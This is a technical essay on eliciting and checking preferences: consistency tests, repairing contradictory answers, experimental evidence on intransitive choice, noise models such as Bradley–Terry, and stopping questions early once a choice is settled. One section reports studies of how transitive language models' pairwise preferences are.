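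An analyst can check whether strict answers form a ranking by examining no more than three items at a time, however many there are. For strength orderings, Suppes explains in *Measurement* that no finite list of such checks is enough for every finite set, a result he and Scott proved in the 1950s in *Foundational aspects of theories of measurement*. The groups of items to examine grow with the set, so Scott's condition is an infinite series of conditions. This isn't a problem in practice, because the linear program tests all the conditions that matter for a given set of answers at once.

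### Two labelling errors

With three labels and two rounds, the job seeker's exchanges had the sequences ad (3, 2), bd (3, 1), ac (2, 2), bc (2, 1), cd (1, 2) and ab (1, 1). Suppose she makes one of two mistakes. In the first case, she swaps the second-round labels of ab and cd. In the second case, she calls bc weak and cd medium in the first round, then answers correctly in the second round, comparing ac with cd and bc with ab.

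| Answers | Exchanges from largest to smallest | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | ad, bd, ac, bc, cd, ab | 1/6 |
| ab and cd swapped in round two | ad, bd, ac, bc, ab, cd | 0 |
| bc weak and cd medium in round one | ad, bd, ac, cd, bc, ab | 1/9 |

In all three cases R1 is the ranking a, b, c, d and R2 is transitive, so a search for cycles finds nothing wrong.

The swap in round two makes the system inconsistent. R2 now has ab above cd and bd above ac, which means

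u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d) and

u(b) − u(d) > u(a) − u(c).

Adding the two conditions gives u(a) − u(d) > u(a) − u(d), or 0 > 0. In the linear program, the first condition becomes p ≥ r + ε and the second becomes r ≥ p + ε, so ε must be zero.

The mistake in round one is more serious because later rounds never revisit the answer it affects, but the resulting order is still consistent. Utilities of 12, 9, 5 and 0 for a, b, c and d fit it. Their differences are 12 for ad, 9 for bd, 7 for ac, 5 for cd, 4 for bc and 3 for ab, which matches the recorded order. Utilities in the proportions 9, 7, 4 and 0 give the largest margin, 1/9.

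That is a smaller margin than the correct answers have, but 1/9 would not make an analyst suspicious. He would conclude that cd is larger than bc and advise her to take the temporary post for certain rather than a gamble with equal chances of the post abroad and no post, though with her true utilities the temporary post is worth 30 and the gamble 40.

Her mistaken answers are someone else's correct answers, so no consistency test can tell the two people apart. Only ten strict orders of the six exchanges fit both the ranking a, b, c, d and some utility function, and a mistake goes undetected if it turns one of these orders into another. Of the five possible swaps of neighbours in this job seeker's order, only swapping bc with cd goes undetected. Swapping ad with bd, or ac with bc, contradicts the ranking. Swapping bd with ac, or cd with ab, produces the contradiction above, because bd must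 rank above ac whenever cd ranks above ab, and vice versa.

The test is better at detecting people who don't take the task seriously. If someone uses three labels evenly but puts the six exchanges in a random order, the chance that the order fits both the ranking and a utility function is 10 in 720, or 1 in 72. By comparison, three in eight people who answered by tossing a coin would pass a test for cycles in the ranking of four consequences.

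To find the mistake in round one, the analyst has to question her again. The boundary question after the last round would be whether cd, the smallest of her medium exchanges, is larger than bc, the largest of her weak ones. She would say no. The boundary questions and the linear program therefore serve different purposes, and an analyst who relies on the strengths should use both.

### Withdrawing the fewest answers

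An analyst who finds contradictions may want to know the fewest answers he must withdraw to remove them. This amounts to finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest answers. Klukowski (2022) uses the same idea, called "nearest adjoining order", to estimate preferences from comparisons that contain random errors.

If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, withdrawing any one of these answers removes the cycle, so the smallest repair doesn't identify the mistake. Mistakes are easier to locate when the two consequences are further apart in the true ordering. If someone with ten consequences wrongly prefers the worst to the best, that answer is in all eight three-way cycles and every other answer is in at most one, so the smallest repair is unique and correct. A mistake between consequences two places apart creates only one cycle, and any of its three answers could be the wrong one.

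In 2006 Noga Alon proved that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard even if the decision maker has compared every pair and never reported a tie, so there is probably no method that is always fast when there are many consequences. This hardly matters for the number of consequences that one person can compare. For ten consequences, a computer can find the best order for each of the 1,024 subsets, starting with the smallest and working up to the full set. At each step, it only has to decide which member of the subset should come last.

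For the strengths, the analyst can extend the linear program to find the fewest strict conditions he must withdraw. He fixes a small margin and adds a variable to each strict condition, equal to 0 if he keeps the condition and 1 if he withdraws it, then minimizes the sum of these variables. This problem is also NP-hard in general, because the variables can't take values between 0 and 1.

He must also decide whether to count comparisons or labels as answers. The decision maker gave labels, and a single wrong label can produce many wrong comparisons in R2. With ten consequences and six labels, the exchange that she put one grade too high was wrongly ranked above seven others, and counting comparisons would treat this one mistake as seven. It seems better to count labels, and to withdraw a label by treating it as c, which keeps the preference but leaves its strength unknown.

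After the swap in round two, the job seeker's analyst can restore consistency by withdrawing the label of ab, cd, ac or bd. He could also keep all the labels and withdraw one of two comparisons. If he withdraws "ab is larger than cd", the remaining answers imply that cd is larger. If he withdraws "bd is larger than ac", they imply that ac is larger, and ab remains larger than cd. Each of these two repairs removes only one comparison, but they lead to opposite recommendations for choosing between an even chance of a or d and an even chance of b or c.

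MACBETH, the method with seven verbal categories, leaves such choices to the decision maker. When her judgements can't be put on a common scale, the software looks for the fewest category changes that would make this possible and suggests them to her. If the job seeker had made the same mistake using MACBETH's six positive categories, with one exchange in each, the software would suggest lowering ab, raising cd, lowering bd or raising ac, each by one category. Showing her all four suggestions summarises the problem fairly. If she saw only one, she might be tempted to accept it because it came from the software.

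### Asking again

García-Zamora and colleagues describe the two usual remedies for inconsistent judgements. An analyst can ask the decision maker to revise her answers, which takes time and is impossible if she is no longer available, or have a computer adjust them, which may replace her opinions with ones she never expressed. When the smallest repairs disagree, as they do here, the computer's choice between them is nearly arbitrary.

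Asking respondents to resolve conflicts during the interview avoids having to reach them again later. Saiko (2009), in *Specific Characteristics of Applying the Paired Comparison Method*, checks each new answer against earlier ones, one triple of items at a time. If there is a conflict, the software shows the respondent an answer to correct. Each of the three comparisons in a triple can go either way or be a tie, which gives 27 combinations, and 14 of them are intransitive.

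From the third row of the comparison table onwards, when answers conflict, Saiko's method treats the newest one as the mistake because the software has already checked the earlier ones. This is a weak reason, since an early slip on neighbouring items causes no conflict when it happens but can cause one twenty questions later. The respondent would then have to change a correct answer to fit a wrong one. It would be fairer to show her all three conflicting answers.

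Saiko had three experts compare 28 items with and without this control. Their estimates were more consistent when they used it, as expected, since the software had them correct the inconsistencies. In his experiments on tables of 20 to 30 items, replacing one judgement with its opposite could change the overall index of consistency by 7 per cent while changing one item's final weight by 30 per cent. The overall score can therefore be good despite a mistake that greatly affects one item.

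If the job seeker's answers about ab and cd contradict her answers about bd and ac, an analyst who asks again should repeat the questions later, in a different order and without mentioning the contradiction. An answer that changes was probably the mistake. If he points out the contradiction, she may change whichever answer is easier to change.

If she gives the same answers again, the contradiction may be part of how she sees the options. Greco, Siraj and Lundy, in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, argue that inconsistent judgements can reflect several points of view in the same person, and that averaging the judgements discards this information. Their method applies to numerical judgements. Any n − 1 of these that connect all n items determine a complete set of values. They use ratios, but the idea is the same with blank cards. Suppose the job seeker puts a two units above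 b, b five units above c, and a only four units above c.

| Answers used | a above b | b above c | a above c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab and bc | 2 | 5 | 7 | a, b, c |
| ab and ac | 2 | 2 | 4 | a, b, c |
| bc and ac | −1 | 5 | 4 | b, a, c |

The directions of her three answers are transitive, yet a ranks above b in only two of the three cases. Greco and colleagues report such proportions instead of a single ranking. Four options and four criteria give more than a million combinations, so they draw random samples of about 20,000. The proportions show how much a conclusion depends on which answers the analyst trusts, but they are probabilities about the person only if each set of answers is equally likely to be right, which is not guaranteed.

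The analyst can't recombine labels as he could numbers, but he can leave a comparison open in a preference system. If the job seeker insists on both of her conflicting answers, he can withdraw both. R2 then contains 13 of the 15 comparisons between her exchanges, and the system is consistent. He can't tell her whether to prefer an even chance of a or d to an even chance of b or c, but he can still tell her to accept the post abroad rather than take an even chance of the post near home or the temporary one, because bc is larger than ab whichever answer was wrong.

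## How well real answers fit a ranking

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same choice between gambles a second time pick the same option about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

Suppose someone has a usual answer to each question and departs from it with probability e, independently each time. If she is asked the same question twice, her answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ a fifth of the time, e is about 0.11, and she would give her usual answer to all 22 questions of a merge insertion only about 7 per cent of the time.

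Someone who changes her answer to a comparison may have slipped, changed her mind, or had no settled preference. Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1960s about which of these explains the cycles in people's answers.

### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles that errors could not explain. He used five gambles, each with one prize. These are the versions that later researchers used, with prizes in 2007 dollars:

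| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| G2 | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| G3 | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| G4 | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| G5 | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Tversky suspected that some people combine lexicographic order with a threshold like Luce's. They choose the gamble with the better chance of winning if the two chances differ by more than some amount, and otherwise choose the one with the larger prize. Someone with a threshold of 2/24 would prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G4, and G4 to G1.

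In "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969), Amos Tversky used five gambles, G1 to G5, in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. He first asked 18 students to choose within the four neighbouring pairs and between G1 and G5, three times each. Eight of them usually took the larger prize in the neighbouring pairs but the better chance between G1 and G5. These eight returned for five weekly sessions and answered each of the ten pairs 20 times in all, with other questions in between. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

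Tversky counted a student as preferring x to y if she chose x at least half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a student who prefers x to y and y to z in this sense also prefers x to z. Five of the eight students had statistically significant violations.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in the test. After they corrected it, only one of the five violations was significant. Later researchers, using more accurate methods, found that three were. The correction had little influence. According to a count published in 2011, Tversky's paper was cited more than 600 times over 20 years, and Iverson and Falmagne's fewer than 25 times.

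### Rankings that change from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that violating weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that someone has cyclic preferences. They imagine a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places three times a week. Two times out of three, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. She has a ranking every day, but it changes, so the majority of her choices form a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox but within one person.

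Some frequencies rule out this explanation. Suppose another adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, and the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time. If he has a ranking every day, both preferences hold on at least 80 per cent of days, and on those days he must also prefer the alumni centre to the coffee shop. If he picks the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain his choices. In general, if P(xy) is the probability of choosing x over y, a mixture of rankings requires

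P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

Choice frequencies that come from a mixture of strict rankings satisfy the triangle inequalities. For forced choices among up to five options, the converse is also true, so any frequencies that satisfy all the triangle inequalities could come from such a mixture. Five options have 20 of these inequalities.

Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one of them, but only one did so significantly, and another was on the borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students, whom they did not screen for signs of cycles. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles, and played one of them for real at the end. The number of students who violated an inequality was:

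- 4 with the gambles in the table above, one of them significantly
- 8 with gambles that all had the same average winnings, one of them significantly
- 6 with prizes such as coffee or film rentals, none of them significantly

The two significant violations came from the same student. With 54 tests at the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about two or three violations. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it rejected the mixture in 77 per cent of simulations based on randomly chosen frequencies that no mixture of rankings could produce.

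But someone who answers by tossing a coin also passes, because she chooses each gamble in a pair half the time and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. Some participants came close to this. The 20 rounds of answers to one set of gambles contain 200 triples, in which a coin-tosser would produce about 50 cycles. One student produced 55 with the second set and still passed. An analyst can't learn much about a person's ranking from such answers, even though a mixture of rankings fits them. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) similarly warn that certain random ways of choosing produce few cycles, so a low number of cycles does not prove that someone has stable preferences.

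### Cycles that come back

Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes that a person answers each question using a ranking newly drawn from their mixture of rankings. Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) contrasts this with a model in which people keep the same true preferences throughout a short session, so if they answer a question differently the second time, one of the answers is an error. This suggests testing whether a cycle reflects true preferences by repeating the questions and checking whether the cycle recurs.

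Suppose someone has a strict ranking of three options and answers each pairwise question wrongly with probability 0.11. Her answers will form a cycle about 10 per cent of the time. If she answers all three questions twice, she will give the same cycle both times in less than 1 per cent of cases. Someone with truly cyclic preferences and the same error rate would give her cycle both times in about half of cases.

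Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, asked 220 people each question four times and estimated that true violations of transitivity occurred at a rate of about 3 per cent. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* tested for the cycles that two theories of choice predict and found that very few people repeated them. *Risky decision making* reports a similar result for another kind of predicted cycle. The answers in that experiment were not independent of each other, which is a problem for the mixture test.

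The 2023 experiment used gambles like those in Butler and Pogrebna's *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018). Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, such as:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

When the prizes are compared in order, X beats Y in two cases out of three, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two, so a rule of choosing the gamble that wins more comparisons produces a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of answers, although more of them went in the opposite direction from the one this rule predicts. When Birnbaum reanalysed the data, he found small but significant violations of transitivity in 4 of the 11 sets of gambles. He then had 22 people answer questions about those four sets 60 times each. Most were transitive, one followed the rule, and six others sometimes gave cyclic answers to at least one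 set.

Some people in that study gave consistent answers that were clearly bad for them. In trials where one gamble paid the same as the other or less, whatever the outcome, five people chose the worse gamble more than half the time, and two chose it all 60 times. Those two people's choices were almost perfectly transitive in 720 other trials.

The evidence for cycles is stronger with Tversky's gambles. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed his data along with four later experiments that used the same gambles at updated prices, covering 90 people in all. In their main model, a person weighs the difference in the chance of winning against the difference in prize, and some weights can produce cyclic preferences. For 41 people, the data strongly supported a version of this model, or of a similar one with a threshold, that violates weak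 stochastic transitivity. They also checked whether each person's other choices had predicted this.

| Did other choices predict cycles? | People | Data support cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 29 | 20 |
| No | 31 | 5 |
| No prediction made | 30 | 16 |

Random slips can't easily explain why one set of a person's answers predicts cycles in another. A mixture of rankings could, if the person draws from the same mixture for both sets. The best evidence against mixtures therefore comes from people whose choices violate the triangle inequalities. For 27 of the 90 participants, Ranyard and colleagues found strong support for a model that violates them.

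Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to tell preferences from noise. They assume that people answer faster when their preference is stronger and that the noise in their preferences averages out to zero. Under these assumptions, if a person has given at least as many answers for x as for y by every deadline, she must like x at least as much as y, whatever the distribution of the noise. They applied this test to two existing sets of repeated choices between gambles, one with 60 people and the other with 30. Among loops of options where the test settled every preference, on average 19 per cent were cyclic in the first data set and 14 per cent in the second. In a typical cycle, people accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning several times in a row, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger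 prize, returning to the first gamble.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. But their theorem applies to exact choice frequencies and response times, which have to be estimated from a limited number of answers. In one of their examples, a person chose G3 over G5 in 12 of 20 trials. Someone indifferent between the two would choose G3 at least 12 times with a probability of about a quarter. So some of the cycles are probably due to chance.

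The evidence suggests that a minority of people have cyclic preferences, mainly between options that trade one advantage for another in small steps. Almost all of this evidence concerns gambles for small sums. In a second experiment, Tversky had people compare hypothetical job applicants on intelligence, emotional stability and social skills, but he asked each question only three times, too few for the later statistical tests. Someone comparing jobs by salary and distance from home could make the same kind of trade-offs, so the analyst should expect some cycles to remain when the questions are repeated.

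### Ties and refusals

Most of these experiments forced people to choose, which can create cycles. If someone is indifferent between three options and picks at random, her majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, whichever odd number of times she is asked about each pair. In a later experiment, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober let people say they were indifferent, and found that a mixture of rankings that allow ties could explain the answers. Five options have 541 such rankings, compared with 120 strict ones.

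Experimenters can test whether people have incomplete preferences by letting them postpone a choice for a small fee. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, because she would be happy with either option now, but someone who can't compare the options might pay for more time. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tried this with choices under risk in 2006 and concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete.

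Forcing people to choose may also make them less consistent. In *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) required one group to choose between real goods and let another defer the choice at a small cost. The choices the second group made were generally more consistent. This supports offering "I cannot compare them" as an answer, even though such answers leave gaps in the ranking.

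Paying to wait is an imperfect sign of incomparability. People may pay because they expect to learn something, and those who can't compare the options may pick one at random to avoid the fee. Another test is to improve one option slightly, as with the raise in the job seeker's example. This breaks a tie, but incomparable options may stay incomparable. The improvement has to be large enough for her to notice but too small to settle a real conflict between the options.

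### Models of random answers

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's value to a person fluctuates, and that she chooses whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If the values are independent and normally distributed with means μ(x) and μ(y) and standard deviations σ(x) and σ(y), she chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives similar results with a simpler formula:

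P(xy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/s)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and s measures how noisy the answers are. Chen and Liu derive it by adding random errors from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, to the utility of each option.

Suppose the job seeker has utilities of 100, 80, 30 and 0 and a noise level of 20. The model predicts these answers:

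| Question | Difference in utility | Chooses the better one | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 20 | 73% | 61% |
| c or d | 30 | 82% | 70% |
| b or c | 50 | 92% | 86% |
| a or c | 70 | 97% | 94% |
| b or d | 80 | 98% | 96% |
| a or d | 100 | 99% | 99% |

The respondent repeats her answer 84 per cent of the time on average, which is within the range that Chen and Liu cite. Any ranking method has to compare neighbouring items directly. If the analyst asks each question once, the chance of getting all three neighbouring pairs right, and hence the ranking, is therefore at most 0.73 × 0.82 × 0.92, or about 55 per cent.

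When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry estimates rank the options by total wins. The model also implies strong stochastic transitivity: if someone usually chooses a over b and b over c, they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. When transitivity fails, the scores can be misleading. For example, the adviser with three classrooms gives each meeting place the same number of wins, so the scores show a false tie.

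### How many more questions noise requires

The simplest remedy for noise is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. To be 95 per cent sure of getting each of the job seeker's preferences right, the analyst needs 11 answers for a and b, five for c and d, and three for b and c, a total of 19 answers instead of three.

For ten consequences, suppose again that every answer is wrong with probability 0.11. An analyst who uses merge insertion and repeats each question until one option has five votes has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding the right ranking. This takes about 125 answers on average and at most 198, compared with 22 without noise. He can reduce the number by repeating only the questions whose answers matter most. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, Gu and Xu (2023) determined the smallest factor by which noise must multiply the number of questions for long lists,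 which is about 2.5 at this error rate.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely for every pair. Real errors are more common between neighbours in the ranking, which makes recovering the ranking harder, but swapping two nearly equal options also matters less. If the person remembers her earlier answers, repeating a question may only repeat the mistake, so experimenters put other questions in between.

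Debreu's idea of inferring the strengths of preferences from choice frequencies also works in the Bradley–Terry model, where the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y is (u(x) − u(y))/s. But this takes far more answers than finding the ranking. It would take about 130 answers to each of the two questions to be 95 per cent sure from frequencies alone that the improvement cd is larger than ab. Asking the job seeker directly which improvement is larger takes one question, and even repeating it several times would save hundreds of answers.

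Chen and Liu use answers about gambles to estimate a utility function for money. They assume that utility rises with the amount, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that the function's slope is bounded. They find the function and the noise level that make the observed choices most likely. Because the questions include only finitely many prizes, a computer can solve this problem efficiently by searching among functions made of straight segments between those prizes.

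Chen and Liu prove bounds on the error of the estimates for a finite number of answers, both at the prizes in the questions and for the whole function. The bound for the whole function depends on the largest gap between neighbouring prizes, because the answers provide no direct information about the amounts in between. The questions must also be varied enough to determine the utility of each prize separately. Chen and Liu suggest using the bounds to design better questions. These results rely on the assumptions about the noise and the shape of the function. They tested the method on a simulated decision maker whose choices followed the model, so the tests don't show how well it would work with people like Tversky's students.

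The method has trouble with both very consistent and very inconsistent people. If some utility function fits every answer, the estimated noise falls to the minimum the analyst allows, because less noise always makes the answers more likely. If no allowed function gives the chosen gambles a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the estimated noise is infinite and the method produces no usable utility function.

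### Asking language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, also asked AI language models to choose between pairs of written descriptions of possible states of the world, drawn from a set of 500. They asked each question several times with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the results and checked random triples for cycles. Cycles were rarer in more capable models. The largest models had cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected if coin tosses decided each choice.

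That is a low rate, but random triples are an easy test because most of the 500 outcomes differ a lot in how desirable they are. People also produce few cycles when the options are far apart. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with experiments that psychologists had designed to test transitivity in people. The models were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. The models in both studies are old by late 2026 standards, so these results may not apply to current ones.

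Forced choice causes the same problem with models as with people, because a model that has no preference must still pick something. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about values depend heavily on how the questions are presented. Pooling answers from both orders of the options removes the effect of order, but it also makes a model that strongly tends to pick the first option look the same as one that picks at random. An analyst should therefore report the results for each order before pooling them.

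Noise is easier to deal with in models than in people. An analyst can ask a model each question in a new conversation, so that it has no memory of its earlier answers, and can easily repeat the question hundreds of times. This makes the assumption of independent errors much more realistic. However, repetition doesn't remove the effects of wording. A thousand answers to the same wording give a very precise estimate of how the model responds to it, but the analyst still has to try other wordings to find out whether the preference holds.

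## Choosing before every question has been asked

The job seeker can answer the firm abroad without a complete ranking. Accepting the post abroad (b) is better than taking an even chance of the post near home (a) or the temporary post (c) if bc is larger than ab. Once she has called bc medium and ab weak, the analyst can advise her to accept, and labels for the other four pairs would not change his advice.

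Jansen and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. After each answer, the analyst checks whether the answers so far determine the choice, and stops once they do.

### Acts, states and dominance

In decision theory, an act is an option whose consequence depends on the state, meaning the way the world turns out. The job seeker has two acts and two states:

| Act | Local firm hires her | Local firm turns her down |
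|---|---|---|
| Accept the post abroad | b | b |
| Decline it | a | c |

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The analyst usually knows neither the utilities nor the probabilities exactly, because the decision maker's answers fit many utility functions and the evidence about the local firm may fit many probability distributions. Statisticians call the set of these distributions a credal set.

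An act is optimal if its expected utility is at least as high as that of every other act, for every utility function and every probability distribution still possible. Jansen and colleagues introduced this rule in 2018 and called it dominance. Suppose the analyst knows only that the local firm's chance of hiring her, p, is at most one half. The expected utility of accepting exceeds that of declining by (1 − p) × bc − p × ab, which is positive for every such p if bc is larger than ab, so her two labels are still enough to settle the choice.

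The maximin rule picks the act whose worst consequence is best. It needs fewer comparisons because it uses only a ranking of the consequences, but it can choose the worse act. Suppose someone ranks four consequences a, b, c, d from best to worst, and for him the difference in value between a and c is larger than the difference between b and d. One act yields d with probability p and a otherwise, and another yields b with probability p and c otherwise. If p is at most one half, the first act has the higher expected utility under every utility function that fits these preferences. Maximin picks the second act because its worst consequence is c, which is better than d.

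Another rule, interval dominance, favours an act only if its lowest possible expected utility is at least as high as the highest possible expected utility of every other act. This is much stricter because it compares acts under different utility functions, although the job seeker has only one. Even if the analyst knows the complete order of her exchanges, accepting can have an expected utility anywhere from 66⅔ to 100 and declining anywhere from 50 to 75, so the ranges overlap. The rule would favour accepting only if the analyst ignored utility functions with margins below 1/18 of the scale, which narrows both ranges until they meet at 72.2.

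### Why an early recommendation stands

Each answer rules out some utility functions, and later answers never restore them. An act that is at least as good as the others under every function in a set is also at least as good under every function in any subset. An act that is optimal after four answers is therefore still optimal after all of them. Jansen and colleagues state this as Proposition 6, for both dominance and interval dominance.

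The proof requires that her answers be true, in the sense of the assumptions for time or label elicitation, and that her true preferences be consistent. If her recorded answers contradict each other, no utility function fits them, so every act passes the test vacuously. The analyst should therefore check the answers for consistency before looking for an optimal act.

Comparing two acts X and Y takes nearly the same linear program as the consistency test. The computer sets the margin to zero and finds the utilities that minimize X's advantage over Y. If that minimum is not negative, X is at least as good as Y. With a credal set, the computer repeats the calculation for each corner of the set, since expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

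The guarantee covers only acts that are already optimal on the answers so far, so Jansen and colleagues warn that early stopping can certify one optimal act but not the full set. Under dominance, any other optimal act must have the same expected utility as the one the analyst has found, and he can look for such ties by running the linear program in the other direction. Early stopping also leaves the remaining acts unranked, so if the firm abroad withdraws its offer, he may have to resume his questions.

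The same idea applies to elections. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) studies how hard it is to compute whether an organiser can stop questioning voters because one candidate will win whatever the remaining answers are.

### Four questions out of twenty-eight

Jansen and colleagues' Example 1 has eight consequences, from a₁ (worst) to a₈ (best). The decision maker can't compare a₂ with a₃, a₄ with a₅, or a₆ with a₇, but she prefers both members of a higher-numbered pair to both members of a lower-numbered one. She must choose between two acts, and the four states are equally likely.

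| Act | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | a₈ | a₅ | a₂ | a₃ |
| X₂ | a₇ | a₆ | a₄ | a₁ |

Even her full ranking would not determine the choice. Only X₁ offers a chance of the best consequence, but X₂ has two chances of reaching one of the top three. The choice depends on how much better a₈ is than a₆ and a₇, and on similar comparisons further down the ranking.

The analyst asks her to compare what the two acts yield in each state, which takes four of the 28 possible questions. She has five positive labels.

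| State | Question | She prefers | Label | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₈ or a₇ | a₈ | 2 | X₁ |
| s₂ | a₅ or a₆ | a₆ | 1 | X₂ |
| s₃ | a₂ or a₄ | a₄ | 2 | X₂ |
| s₄ | a₃ or a₁ | a₃ | 3 | X₁ |

Writing u₁ for the utility of a₁ and so on, four times the advantage of X₁ in expected utility is

[(u₈ − u₇) − (u₆ − u₅)] + [(u₃ − u₁) − (u₄ − u₂)].

The first bracket is positive because label 2 is higher than label 1, and the second because label 3 is higher than label 2. X₁ is therefore better under every utility function that fits these four answers, and by Proposition 6 the answers to the other 24 questions can't change that. For example, utilities of 0, 10, 16, 20, 24, 30, 31 and 40 for a₁ to a₈ fit all her true preferences and give expected utilities of 22.5 for X₁ and 20.25 for X₂.

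The result depends on where the boundaries between labels fall. If she had also given label 3 to a₄ over a₂, the second bracket could be positive or negative, and the analyst would have to ask her to compare those two exchanges directly.

Jansen and colleagues show that X₁ is still optimal if the analyst knows only that s₁ is at least as likely as s₂, s₂ at least as likely as s₄, and s₄ at least as likely as s₃. In each bracket, the larger exchange then has at least as much weight as the smaller one. The comparison of s₂ with s₄ isn't needed.

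They also give a version with response times of 0.3 seconds for a₈ over a₇, 0.5 for a₆ over a₅, 0.2 for a₃ over a₁ and 0.35 for a₄ over a₂, which leads to the same choice. These times don't quite fit the example, because in her true preferences a₄ over a₂ is a larger improvement than a₈ over a₇, so under Assumption 1 she should have chosen a₄ over a₂ faster. The slip doesn't affect the choice because neither bracket compares those two exchanges.

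A slip by the decision maker could do more damage. Suppose she means to choose a₃ over a₁ but clicks on a₁, with the same label. The analyst would then recommend X₂, and no consistency test could reveal the mistake, because the four questions involve eight different consequences and their answers can't contradict one another. Stopping early skips the questions that might have exposed the error. Repeating the four questions later as a check would bring the total to eight, still far fewer than 28.

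Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Construction* that if an analyst treats every answer as a strict condition, one wrong answer can permanently exclude the person's true preferences. Their method gives each possible utility function a probability and uses the Bradley–Terry model to update it after each answer. A wrong answer makes the true function less probable, but later answers can raise its probability again. The analyst gets a probable recommendation instead of a certain one, which seems the better choice for people who change their answers about a fifth of the time.

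### Questions guided by earlier respondents

Jansen and colleagues note that one obvious way to choose questions, comparing two acts state by state, doesn't extend directly to three or more acts. They therefore tried using data from earlier respondents. They added a third act X₃, which yields a₁, a₄, a₆ and a₇ in the four states, and ran 100 simulated interviews with the decision maker from Example 1.

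When the analyst drew pairs at random, he needed a median of 14 questions before he could choose, with an interquartile range of four. When he asked first about the pairs on which the largest proportion of 100 earlier respondents agreed, the median fell to 12 and the interquartile range to one.

This saving is small, even though the test was favourable. The earlier respondents were simulated too, and their preferences were scattered around the decision maker's own, with larger departures less likely. Jansen and colleagues explain that the saving is small because she can compare all but three of the 28 pairs, so almost any question gets a useful answer. The third act also adds little difficulty, because it yields the same four consequences as X₂ in different, equally likely states and so has the same expected utility. The four questions from Example 1 would still decide the choice, so knowing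 the acts saves ten questions, compared with two for knowing the earlier respondents.

Data from earlier respondents help more when respondents fall into groups. In a second simulation, half of the 250 earlier respondents ranked the eight consequences in roughly one order, and the other half in roughly the reverse order. Overall, each pair split the respondents about evenly, so asking about the pair with the most agreement was no better than asking at random. Both methods took a median of 15 questions.

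A better rule took 11 questions. After each answer, the analyst considers only the earlier respondents who agree with all the decision maker's answers so far. For each open pair, he subtracts the share of all respondents who prefer x to y from the share of this subgroup who do, then multiplies the difference by the size of the subgroup. He asks about the pair with the highest score. For example, if 95 per cent of a subgroup of 120 prefer x to y, compared with 50 per cent of all respondents, the score is 120 × 0.45 = 54. A few answers are enough to show which group she belongs to, and the analyst can then use that group's answers to predict the rest of hers.

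Peters and Procaccia, in *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting*, use earlier rankings in the opposite way, choosing the question whose answer is hardest to predict. They build the full ranking by inserting one item at a time. Before each question, the analyst calculates the probability of each possible position for the new item, then asks for the comparison that comes closest to splitting the total probability in half. Ordinary binary insertion always takes three questions to place an item in a list of seven. If nine in ten earlier respondents ranked the new item above all seven, comparing it with the current leader first takes at most 1.3 questions on average.

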